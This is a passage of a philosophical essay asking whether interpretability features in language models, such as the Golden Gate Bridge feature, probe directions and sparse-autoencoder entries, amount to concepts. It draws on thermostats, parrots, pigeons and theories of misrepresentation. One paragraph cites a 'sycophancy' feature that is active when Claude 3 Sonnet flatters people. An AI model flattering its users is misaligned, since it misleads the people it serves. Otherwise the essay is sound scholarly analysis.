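# Do Neural Network Features Count as Concepts?

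## What are network features, and what does it take to possess a concept?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks, which are made of simple numerical units and underlie today's language and image systems. Engineers choose a network's layout and an objective, which for a language model is predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). A learning algorithm then adjusts the connections between units to improve the predictions. Because nobody writes down the rules the network follows, researchers have to find out afterwards what it encodes and in what form.

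Researchers have found internal states of language models that respond to mentions of one particular bridge, a country, or a security hole in computer code, and papers often call these states concepts. Philosophers use the same word for something more demanding. On most accounts, a thinker must do more than react to bridges to have the concept of a bridge. The researchers and philosophers may therefore be talking past each other, and to tell whether they are, we need to know fairly exactly what each group means by "concept".

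### Features as directions

A network processes its input in layers. For any input, each unit (or neuron) in a layer takes a numerical value, and the list of those values is the layer's activation. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, a list of several thousand fixes a point in a space with that many dimensions, where lengths and angles work as they do on paper. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream at any depth as the token's starting list plus everything the layers so far have added to it. This additive structure is a large part of why the stream is a convenient place to look for features.

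Researchers first looked for meaning in single neurons, and sometimes found it. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, mentions neurons in text classifiers that track sentiment, and units in image networks that are active when a picture shows wheels or grass. But many neurons respond strongly to several things that have no connection a person can see. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and they are the main reason attention has shifted from neurons to directions in activation space.

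A direction is a weighted mixture of neurons. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the example of furriness. If training has shaped a layer so that furry things push its activation in a particular direction, then the activation's projection onto that direction, which is how far it extends that way, measures how strongly the layer registers furriness. For a direction of length one, the projection is the sum of the products of the activation's and the direction's corresponding entries.

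The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode properties as directions in their activations. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which every concept has its own direction and any activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, from a weak form, in which this is true of some concepts. The evidence for the weak form is good. Against the strong form, they cite properties that networks spread over several interacting subspaces and computations that depend on nonlinear steps. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings. Its limits matter for whether features count as concepts because nearly all the evidence concerns directions, and a network might hold something concept-like in a form that a search limited to directions would miss.

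A layer with a thousand neurons can have at most a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but a model of most of the world's text presumably has to represent far more than a thousand things. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use more feature directions than they have dimensions, at nearly right angles to one another. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with one another. In a layer of two neurons, for example, one feature might lie along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). An input with activation (3, 0) contains the first feature at strength 3 and none of the second, yet its projection on the second direction is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. According to Beckmann and Queloz, networks can tolerate this interference because any one passage involves only a few features, so clashes are rare, and because the thresholds between layers cut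 off weak spurious values.

For a fixed tolerance in the angles, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this with a widely circulated but incorrect figure of 100,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, all at 88 to 92 degrees from one another. With that many vectors in 100 dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle, averaged over all pairs, is at least about 0.01, so some pairs must be more than five degrees from a right angle. The exponential growth still holds, but fitting that many vectors requires looser angles or many more dimensions, and large models do have many more. Superposition itself remains unproven. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are no more features than neurons.

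### Two ways of finding a feature

The older method starts from a label. A researcher picks a property, such as whether a sentence is a question, collects inputs with and without it, records the activation for each, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear classifier used this way is called a linear probe. It consists of a list of weights and a threshold, and it outputs "yes" when the weighted sum of the activation exceeds the threshold. The list of weights is a direction in activation space, and that direction is the feature. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probing classifiers to predict syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from the activations of language networks. Later work used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama-2, an open model from Meta.

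A probe that predicts a property from a layer's activations shows only that the property can be decoded from that layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims by the causal question they answer, and their running example is a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. Even if a probe on some layer predicts whether the model will refuse, the model may not represent refusal there, and later layers may not use the information. Some other property, encoded earlier, could cause both the activation and the refusal.

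A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works in the opposite order, features first and labels afterwards. It is a second, auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of the first, with no information about what any input was about. Call the activation x. The encoder assigns each entry i in a large dictionary a strength

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where training sets the list eᵢ and the number cᵢ, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder holds a direction dᵢ for each entry and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, with b a constant list:

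x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … (one term for each entry)

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity, the loss, small on average over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the active entries, which drives most entries to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to reconstruction error. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to match, which would nearly eliminate the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

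A toy case shows what this does. Take a layer of two neurons and a dictionary of three entries with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. Let b be zero and λ be 0.1, and let the activation x be (3, 4). Suppose the encoder's three lists equal the three directions, with constants −4, −4 and −0.2. Then

f₁ = ReLU(3 − 4) = 0

f₂ = ReLU(4 − 4) = 0

f₃ = ReLU(1.8 + 3.2 − 0.2) = 4.8

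The reconstruction is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). It misses x by (0.12, 0.16), a squared error of 0.04, and the penalty is 0.1 × 4.8 = 0.48, for a loss of 0.52. An encoder that used the first two entries instead, at strengths 3 and 4, would reconstruct x exactly, but its penalty, and therefore its loss, would be 0.1 × 7 = 0.70. Training therefore moves towards using the single entry, despite the small error.

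If the first direction tracked French text and the second legal text, the third entry would look like a feature for French legal text. But it would be in the dictionary because it lowers the sparsity penalty, whether or not the network ever treats that combination as a unit. This is one reason to doubt that SAE features are real parts of the model, a question that a separate body of experiments addresses.

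Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the loss above in *Scaling Monosemanticity* to train three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on any token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One entry in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Beckmann and Queloz build much of their case for conceptual understanding on it. Training does not name the entries, so to name one, a researcher or another language model reads the passages on which it is strongest and works out what they have in common.

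Once researchers have a direction from either method, they can steer the model with it. They add a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs, or fix an SAE entry at a chosen strength, and observe how the output changes. If raising a feature makes the model mention bridges, the direction has some influence on bridge talk, which a probe alone cannot establish. Joshi and colleagues mention directions that make an accurate probe but do not reliably change behaviour when researchers steer along them. Even when steering works, Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that pushes a model towards refusing may be one of several structures involved in refusal.

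A circuit is the set of components or features that jointly produce a single behaviour, along with the connections that carry information between them. In one much-studied circuit, two attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another) together let the model pick up a pattern from its input text. Some philosophical accounts define a concept by what leads to it and what follows from it. Circuits are probably the most relevant evidence from interpretability for these accounts.

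### What interpretability papers mean by "concept"

In this literature, "concept" usually means a property for which people have a label. Templeton and colleagues introduce features as the "meaningful concepts" that networks represent as directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines features as human-interpretable properties that activations encode. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), on the automatic labelling of features, assumes that each feature corresponds to a concept and leaves open only which concept it is. Barez and colleagues define concepts more broadly, as reusable units of information that may lack any human name, but they too reserve "feature" for representations that match a concept people can interpret. By contrast, Joshi and colleagues call a feature "simply a subspace" of the activation space and leave it to further experiments to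 show whether that subspace means anything.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a second ambiguity. "Feature" sometimes means a part of the model, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the part the vehicle and the property the content. A direction that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge is a set of numbers in a computer, not the bridge itself, and it helps to keep the word "feature" for the direction.

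This usage does not settle whether a network has concepts. A feature's label is a description, written by a person or by a model trained on human writing, that fits the passages on which the feature was active. The concept in that description belongs to whoever wrote it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) similarly argues that being able to describe a feature does not show that it corresponds to a concept people reason with, or that the description captures the feature's role in the computation.

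Freiesleben, who found machine-learning researchers vague on the matter, proposes a stricter test. A part of a model represents a learned concept if it is active for instances of the concept, and if removing or altering the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For addition, the part would have to be active whenever the model adds, and without it the model would have to fail at sums that it used to get right. This improves on labelling because it requires an intervention as well as a correlation. But Freiesleben means "represents" in the sense that the letter *m* in Newton's law of gravity represents mass. Equations do not have concepts, so a feature could pass this test without settling whether the model possesses the concept.

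### Three things that philosophers call a concept

Philosophers also disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) starts from the fairly uncontroversial idea that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, then describes three views about what kind of thing these building blocks are.

On the first view, concepts are mental representations that work somewhat like the words of an inner language. Suppose Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and comes to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. The first two beliefs can cause the third because all three are built from the same small set of concepts, DAVE, CATHY, BEN and TALLER (philosophers write concepts in capitals). According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this is now the standard view in that field. The view explains how a finite mind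 can think an unlimited number of thoughts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that people seem to believe many things without having any matching representation in their heads. For example, most people believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, though very few have ever had that thought.

The second view identifies concepts with abilities. Having the concept CAT might mean being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett, who defended this view, argued that inner symbols explain nothing, because we would still have to ask what gives them their meaning, just as we do with spoken words. Critics reply that the view explains little about mental processes, and that the abilities themselves need an explanation, which will probably involve inner representations.

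On the third view, concepts are abstract objects, the meanings of words and phrases, which different people can grasp. They are usually modelled on what the logician Gottlob Frege called senses. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, but someone can learn something from being told that Orwell is Blair and not from being told that Orwell is Orwell, so the two names must differ in sense. Christopher Peacocke, who holds a view of this kind, argues that there may be concepts no human will ever acquire, which would be impossible if concepts were items in people's minds. Defenders of mental representations answer that a type of representation can exist even if no one ever has an instance of it.

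A network feature is a particular thing with causes and effects. On the first view, it is at least the right sort of thing to be a concept. On the second, it could only be something that underlies an ability, and on the third, it could not be a concept, just as an ink mark is not a meaning. The second and third views don't by themselves justify dismissing the claims in interpretability papers, because on every view something inside a thinker presumably accounts for the thinker's having the concept. Peacocke himself does not object to sorting mental representations by the concepts whose possession they make possible. Whichever view is right, it is therefore better to ask whether a model, by having a certain feature, meets the conditions for possessing the concept in the feature's label.

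### Having a concept and falling under one

Polaris falls under the concept of a star but does not possess that concept, as people who think of it as a star do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* distinguishes these two relations and ties possession to knowledge: nobody can know that the sun is a star without being able to think it, and nobody can think it without possessing the concept of a star. It says that reliably separating red things from yellow ones requires the concepts RED and YELLOW if one does so by knowing the difference between them. A machine in a packing plant may reliably sort red tomatoes from yellow ones without such knowledge, and the only concepts involved are those of the engineer who built it. A network feature that is active for all and only the texts about bridges could likewise pick out those texts without the network possessing the concept of a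 bridge. A researcher who labels the feature is classifying it, as a person does when sorting tomatoes.

Sorting things into categories is only a small part of conceptual thought. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) argues that a concept gives a thinker access to a store of information about a category and is also a component the thinker can use in reasoning. Shea asks the reader to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Most people can say roughly what it does with its claws and whether the gown flaps, though they have never seen such a thing. Shea remarks that psychologists have mostly studied how people categorise things put in front of them, while much of our thinking with concepts isn't prompted by anything in front of us. Similarly, experiments on features mostly record how strongly a feature responds to a given text.

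Four conditions on possessing a concept bear directly on features. First, it takes more than a detector, a state that reliably occurs when a property is present, since even a smoke alarm has one. Second, it must be possible to misapply the concept, so that a state set off by the wrong thing counts as a mistake. Third, concepts must recombine. The best-known statement of this condition is Gareth Evans's generality constraint, which holds that anyone who can think that a is F can also think that a is G, for every G of which they have a conception. Fourth, the concept must have an inferential role, meaning that thoughts containing it lead to other thoughts, and follow from them, in the right ways, as "he is a bachelor" leads to "he is unmarried".

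These four conditions fall short of a definition. Freiesleben thinks it may be impossible to give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a concept, and points out that learning a concept comes in degrees. For example, a child can be good at adding positive numbers and still go wrong when one number is negative. A feature could likewise meet one of the four conditions well and another barely.

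## Is a unit that detects a property already a concept of it?

In an older mechanical thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools, which closes a switch and turns on the heating. The strip detects cold very reliably, but few people would say the thermostat has the concept of cold. If a feature in a language model detects bridges in the same way, that is no better reason to say the model has the concept of a bridge.

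The philosopher Robert Brandom's example of a parrot counters the idea that the thermostat lacks a concept only because it is crude or has no words. Someone trains the parrot to squawk "That's red" in just the circumstances in which a person would report seeing something red. Brandom says that the parrot and the person share a reliable differential responsive disposition, a dependable tendency to respond differently to different kinds of things. But on his account, the person is reporting a colour while the parrot is only making a noise, because the parrot does not grasp what follows from a thing's being red.

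The parrot example is awkward for interpretability because it assumes perfect accuracy, and the parrot still lacks something, as the tomato-sorting machine does. Making a detector more accurate would therefore not help.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, grants that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal, such as 70 degrees, though it doesn't have beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. But if something as simple as a thermostat can represent a property, then showing that a feature represents the bridge is weaker evidence that the feature is a concept of the bridge than one might have hoped.

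### Pigeons that sort photographs

Animals are a harder case than thermostats, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether sorting is enough to credit them with concepts. *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976) reports three experiments with eleven pigeons. The pigeons saw slides with and without trees in one experiment, water in another, and a particular woman in the third. The water ranged from the Atlantic seen from the air to small puddles, and the photographs of the woman were taken over about a year. Pecking a key sometimes brought food if the slide showed the tree, water or woman, and never did otherwise.

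After about 75 days of training, Herrnstein and colleagues ran sessions in which the pigeons saw only new photographs. They scored each session by the probability that a pigeon pecked faster at a positive slide than at a negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who build classifiers call this measure the "area under the curve". The average of the pigeons' median scores was 0.853 for trees and 0.790 each for water and the woman. The pigeons did about as well on new photographs as in sessions that mixed old and new ones, so they had not simply memorised the slides.

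Herrnstein and colleagues concluded that the pigeons had a concept of a class of natural objects, or at least of pictures of them. Many psychologists have since favored a more modest explanation, that a pigeon learns a few visual cues, perhaps a leafy texture or a branching outline, and pecks at any new picture with enough of them. To guard against the pigeons using a single cue, the experimenters included celery and a vine climbing a cement wall among the slides without trees, and many of the slides without water showed something shiny, smooth or blue. These controls make it unlikely that the pigeons relied on one cue, but they could still have used a mixture.

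The cue explanation doesn't settle the matter, because people presumably recognise trees by visual cues too. The bigger difference is what people can do after recognising a tree, such as wonder how old it is or expect it to lose its leaves in autumn. The experiment only let pigeons respond to the category by pecking, so even perfect sorting could not have shown whether they had more than the ability to sort. Experiments that record only when a feature is active have the same limitation.

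### Testing the Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature is the Golden Gate Bridge feature from the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained. They tested how closely its activity matched the presence of the bridge in the input, and then what happened when they changed that activity.

The check on activity tested specificity, meaning whether the bridge is in the text when the feature is active. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, graded roughly 1,000 activations drawn from the text used to train the dictionary. The scale ran from 0, for text unrelated to the bridge, to 3, for text that the label fitted cleanly. The strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge. Weaker ones included similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks.

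Beckmann and Queloz explain that the specificity test matters because a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also be active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. The smallest dictionary contains such a broad feature, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. The test rules out these broader labels, at least for strong activations.

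Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength might track the model's confidence that the bridge is present, or how central an example the text is, or that the weak activations might just reflect interference between features that are not quite perpendicular. They chose this feature and the three others they tested in the same way because all four were easy to interpret, and they don't present them as typical. Chalmers finds it somewhat questionable to rely on Claude's own judgement of what a text is about, although Templeton's team checked some of the grades by hand.

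A feature can be highly specific and still miss most of what its label covers. Suppose a collection of text has 500 passages about the bridge, and a feature is strongly active on 100 of them and nowhere else. The feature passes the specificity test but misses the other 400 passages, perhaps because it responds only to passages about photographing the bridge. A feature's sensitivity is the proportion of relevant passages on which it is active, and testing for it would rule out labels that are too broad.

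Templeton and colleagues give no rate for sensitivity. They say it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and that many features may stand for something narrower than the examples suggest. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge through the model in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature each time. That is encouraging, but a few encyclopedia sentences that all define the bridge are a small and easy sample.

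Even if the model scored perfectly on both tests, it would be in the same position as the parrot. Beckmann and Queloz accept this. They point out that a network that learns to predict text efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text, so finding one that correlates with the bridge doesn't show that it is about the bridge.

### Information that is present but unused

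Linear probes raise the same problem more sharply, because researchers train a probe to find a correlation, and it will usually find one if one exists. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a well-known case in which researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The model learned to give legal moves a high probability. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the classifiers were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

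As with the refusal probe, the model may still not use this information when it picks a move, and a toy network shows how that can happen. Take a layer of two neurons. The first has the value 1 when the sentence is a question and −1 when it isn't. The second has the value 1 when the sentence is in French and −1 otherwise. Suppose that the next layer computes

output = 5 × (first neuron) + 0 × (second neuron)

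A probe with weights (0, 1) and a threshold of zero identifies French sentences without error. But the network outputs 5 for both a French question and an English question, so language makes no difference to the output. The probe can't detect this because it is trained only to match the researcher's labels, regardless of what the network does next.

Goldstein and Levinstein therefore treat carrying information and affecting behaviour as separate conditions on representation. Chalmers similarly distinguishes what brings a state about, which is upstream of it, from what the state brings about, which is downstream. Many theories of mental content now appeal to both. Explaining content by the information a state carries works fairly well for perception but less well for abstract notions such as democracy. Explaining it by how the state is used works better for abstract notions, but often does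 not settle what the state represents.

To find out whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to intervene on them. In Othello-GPT, they changed an activation that a probe decoded as a black tile on a certain square until the probe decoded it as a white one. The model then made moves that fit a board with a white tile there. If the model had ignored the information about that square, as the toy network ignores French, the edit would not have changed its moves.

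### Steering the bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues fixed the strength of the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value. Normally, when asked about its physical form, Claude 3 Sonnet answers that it has none and that it is an AI. With the feature fixed at the high value, its answer began "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and went on to describe the orange colour, the towers and the suspension cables. When they fixed a feature for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum, the model's advice on getting to a grocery store down the street changed from walking to walking across a bridge.

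This rules out the possibility that the direction is a correlate with no effect on the model's output, like the second neuron in the toy network. It also supports the labels, which the team had worked out only from texts on which the features were active. The effects on the model's output fitted those labels even in contexts where the features would normally have been inactive.

It doesn't follow that the model uses the feature when nobody is interfering. Change the toy network so that the next layer computes

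output = 5 × (first neuron) + ReLU(second neuron − 10)

and suppose that on ordinary text the second neuron never goes above 3. The added term is then always zero, and the second neuron has no influence on anything the network ever does. Now fix it at ten times its maximum, which is 30. The added term jumps to 20 and the output changes dramatically. Steering has found a route from the neuron to the output that ordinary text never takes. Real features are unlikely to have such a neat threshold, but networks are full of nonlinear steps, so an experiment at ten times the maximum can't by itself exclude something like it.

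Other experiments in the same study come closer to testing ordinary use. One feature is active on many kinds of mistake in computer code, such as a misspelt variable name or a division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers increased the feature's activation on correct code, the model's output included a message for an error that did not exist. When they suppressed it on faulty code, the model predicted the result that the code would have given without the fault. The second experiment is better evidence of what the feature ordinarily contributes, because it suppresses the feature on an input where it would normally be active.

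An addition feature passed a similar test. It is active on a function's name if the function adds numbers, but not if a function with the same name multiplies them. It also responds to a function that only calls another function that adds. The researchers estimate that this feature is among the ten that contribute most to the model's answer when it computes the result of code that adds numbers. When they switched the feature on for code that involved no addition, the model treated the code as if it added numbers.

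### Is a feature a "functional analogue" of a concept?

Beckmann and Queloz use this evidence to argue that a model has conceptual understanding, the most basic of the three kinds they distinguish, if it has features that connect different descriptions of the same thing. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or appearances are connected. Someone might refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or as an Art Deco structure painted International Orange, and a model that predicts text well has to treat all of these as references to one thing. Beckmann and Queloz argue that it does so by forming a single internal representation that all the descriptions activate. Human concepts also link different descriptions to one thing, so they call the feature a functional analogue of a concept.

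Beckmann and Queloz support the claim with two criteria beyond correlation, which they take from recent work by Yetman and by Williams on when an internal state of a language model represents something. First, the state must play a causal role in the mechanisms behind the model's robust behaviour concerning that thing. Second, the model must exploit the state in a way that explains its success at some task. They think steering shows that the model actively exploits the bridge feature.

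I find the evidence for the causal role convincing, apart from the reservation about extreme values. The evidence for exploitation seems weaker, because getting a chatbot to claim it is a bridge doesn't show that the feature helps it succeed at a task. Beckmann and Queloz do mention a relevant task, naming the orange bridge in San Francisco. To show that the feature explains success at this task, researchers would want to remove it and see whether the model then gets the answer wrong while still answering questions about other bridges. The experiments on code errors and addition come closer to this test than the one in which the chatbot claimed to be a bridge.

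### The coffee feature and the coffins

Well-chosen examples can't show how common such features are. In January 2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reported an attempt to repeat the main results on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model. The researchers used public sparse autoencoders for all 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features, and labels written by another language model. They counted a feature as interpretable only if it passed Freiesleben's two-part test, on activity and causal effect.

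Some features behaved as their labels suggested when tested. One labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activity rose steadily over four groups of sentences that ran from unrelated to closely related to coffee. Raising its activity made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Lowering it removed coffee from a sentence about a Brazilian crop that is part of a Swedish breakfast. A much more abstract feature, for regret and sadness, also behaved as labeled.

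Others had labels that were plainly wrong. A late-layer feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Given a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "coffin", but when the researchers suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket". A "Morocco" feature was active on "morsel" and "morals". A feature labelled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences was just as active on the exposure of a photograph.

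The researchers also compared five coffee-related features from a single layer. For each, they wrote a list of ten terms matching its label, such as "Urban roast bar" for the one about cafés. If the labels marked real differences, each feature should have scored highest of the five on its own list, but only two did. On the terms for coffee's cultural significance, the feature with that label scored 1.09, while the general coffee feature scored 4.16. One of the five, supposedly about drinks and "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

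Steering was erratic too. With a tennis feature at strength 1, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at strength 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5 and tea at strength 6, and by strength 8 the grammar was breaking down. When the researchers raised a pigeon feature and prompted the model for an example of a bird, it named the American robin at every strength they tried.

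It is unclear how damaging these failures are, because the researchers picked their examples to make a point, as Templeton's team did, and they give no failure rate. Their dictionaries were also about a thousand times smaller than the one that contained the bridge feature, so one would expect coarser features. Some of the failures come from the labelling model, and the feature itself may be orderly. For example, the "coff" feature is active on "coff" and influences whether the model writes "coff", so its activation and steering results are consistent with each other but not with its label.

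A feature that is sensitive, specific and causally effective can still be a detector for a string of letters. Interventions show that the model uses the feature, and comparing their effects with the activations may correct a wrong label, as it did in this study. But the interventions would have worked equally well whether the feature detected the string "coff" or tracked coffee.

### Two reasons why a good feature may not be a concept

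In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) adopts a deliberately undemanding account of concept possession. It requires only two kinds of ability, not mental states or consciousness. A network has a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, if its activation patterns pick those things out. It has the concept's meaning if it also represents some of the inferences that go with the concept, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs.

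The parrot has the first ability but lacks the second, so even this account requires more than detection. Räz thinks that networks partly achieve the second. An image network trained to recognise scenes developed a unit for aeroplanes while learning to tell airfields and hangars from other places, although aeroplanes were not one of the categories it was given. Räz takes units like this one, which help with several categories, as evidence that the network has learned relations between concepts.

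Räz is more sceptical that anyone can tell which concepts those are. Researchers identify a unit's concept from a set of examples, and any set of examples fits more than one concept. The network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane. More examples can rule out some of the candidates, as the coffin did for "coff", but they may never leave just one. This indeterminacy also makes it hard to say when a feature has made a mistake.

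Chalmers has a different worry, which would remain even if every label were accurate. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is labeled "sycophancy" and, as Chalmers describes it, is active when the model is being sycophantic. But a system can flatter people without having the concept of sycophancy, just as a toddler can be cranky without having the concept of crankiness. A brain state that occurred whenever the toddler was cranky would be a sign of her mood, but it wouldn't show that she had the concept. Chalmers allows that the model might have the concept of sycophancy, for instance if it had the explicit goal of being sycophantic, but doesn't think the results show this.

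Steering can't show whether a model has the concept of sycophancy, because raising a sycophancy feature should produce more flattery either way. A more informative test is whether the same feature is active when the model reads about somebody else's flattery, or about flattery in general. Templeton and colleagues report this pattern for security vulnerabilities, where some features respond both to vulnerable code and to abstract discussion of vulnerabilities. Such a feature is harder to dismiss as merely a trait of the model.

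### How much of the objection does causal evidence answer?

The thermostat seems to meet both of Yetman and Williams's criteria. The bend in its strip plays a causal role in turning on the heating, and the thermostat exploits that bend, which explains how the room stays warm. This doesn't count against them as criteria for representation, since Chalmers accepts that thermostats represent temperatures. But it means that meeting them can't be what separates a thinker with concepts from a thermostat.

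The same is true of the parrot. If an experimenter found the brain state that produces its squawk and stimulated that state at ten times its normal strength, the parrot would say "That's red" all day, whatever was in front of it. This would show that the state causes the squawk, but it would give no new reason to credit the parrot with the concept of red.

The objection therefore combines two complaints. The first is that a feature only correlates with a property and has no effect in the network, so the researcher has read the concept into it. The interventions show that this is wrong about the code-error and addition features, and probably about the bridge feature. The second complaint is that the feature is a detector wired to a response. The interventions weaken this complaint much less and do not answer it.

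The thermostat's bend always has the same effect and the parrot's state produces one noise, but the effects of the code-error feature depend on context. Raising it on correct code yielded an error message, and lowering it on faulty code yielded the result of the corrected program. In one case, where the prompt invited a new line of code, lowering it led the model to rewrite the code without the bug. Steering the bridge feature brought in the bridge's colour and towers as well as its name. This looks more like Shea's idea of a concept as a way into a store of information than like a switch. But the feature also has to lead the model from "this is a bridge" to the things that follow from being a bridge, not merely to words that often appear near it. Raising a single feature to see what comes out is a poor way to tell these apart.

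## Can a feature be wrong about what it represents?

Someone who sees a horse in a dark field and thinks "there's a cow" has made a mistake, but only because the thought is about cows. If it meant "there's a cow, or a horse in the dark", it would be true. Philosophers say that concepts are normative, meaning that there are right and wrong ways to apply them. For a feature to be a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, it must be possible for some of its activations to be mistakes, and something has to explain what makes them mistakes.

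On the simplest theory of representation, a state can't be wrong about what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls this the crude causal theory, which says that a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. Suppose a small fox sets off the state that cats usually set off in Joan. On this theory her state can't represent cats, because something else has caused it. At best it represents "cat or small fox", in which case Joan was right. Any apparent mistake is instead counted as part of what the state represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, because the theory produces contents joined by "or".

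In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply the problem to neural networks. They criticise the claim, based on similarities between models' activations, that large models converge on a single representation of reality. They argue that such statistical evidence cannot distinguish a correct activation from an error or noise.

Suppose the bridge feature is active on 1,000 passages, of which 600 are about the Golden Gate Bridge, 250 about other bridges, 100 about other sights in San Francisco and 50 about nothing related. If the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, it is wrong 400 times. If it represents bridges, it is wrong 150 times, and if it represents bridges or San Francisco sights, 50 times. A label that lists everything in the sample fits best, but only because no activation in the sample could then be an error.

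A researcher could use only a feature's strong activations to decide what it represents. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, nearly all of these were on references to the bridge. But the researcher chose the threshold for a strong activation, and a strong activation on some other bridge would still leave open whether the feature was wrong or represented more than the Golden Gate Bridge.

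### Which activations could be mistakes?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists several kinds of causes of a "dog" state that a theory has to exclude from the state's content. They include lookalikes such as foxes, direct interference such as electrodes in the brain, questions such as "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", and intermediate steps such as the image of a dog on the retina. The bridge feature has a counterpart to each. Other suspension bridges are lookalikes. Steering, which led Claude to say that it was the bridge, is like the electrodes. A question about San Francisco's orange bridge may activate the feature without naming the bridge. Text is the intermediate step, since the model has no direct contact with the bridge.

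Not all of these are mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that someone who thinks of dogs on hearing the question about Fido does not have a false belief. Similarly, weak activity on a passage about Alcatraz could be closer to being reminded of the bridge than to mistaking Alcatraz for it. Nothing in the activation marks it as a judgement, so to call it an error, we would need to know whether the rest of the model uses it as a sign that the thing described is the bridge or only that it has something to do with the bridge.

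Activation strength matters too. If it tracks the model's confidence, as Templeton's team suggested it might, then weak activation on a similar bridge is a reasonable low-confidence guess, and only strong activation would be a mistake.

### Four attempts to make room for error

One natural repair is to let only the causes that operate under normal conditions determine the content. The content of "dog" would then exclude a fox seen at dusk. But the state might now represent "dog under normal conditions", and it would still have retinal images among its normal causes. For a feature, normal conditions would presumably mean ordinary text. This would exclude activations caused by steering, but not the weak activations on other bridges, which occurred on ordinary text.

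The philosopher Fred Dretske uses learning to explain how a representation can be wrong. On his account, a state indicates a bridge if there is a bridge and, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of a bridge is 1. Indication can't be mistaken, because nothing indicates a bridge where there is none. But Dretske defines a representation as a state whose *function* is to indicate something, and a state can fail to perform its function. A state can acquire this function when learning recruits it because of what it indicates. On this view, a feature's activity on a passage about San Francisco's Bay Bridge would be an error if training had recruited the feature to indicate the Golden Gate Bridge.

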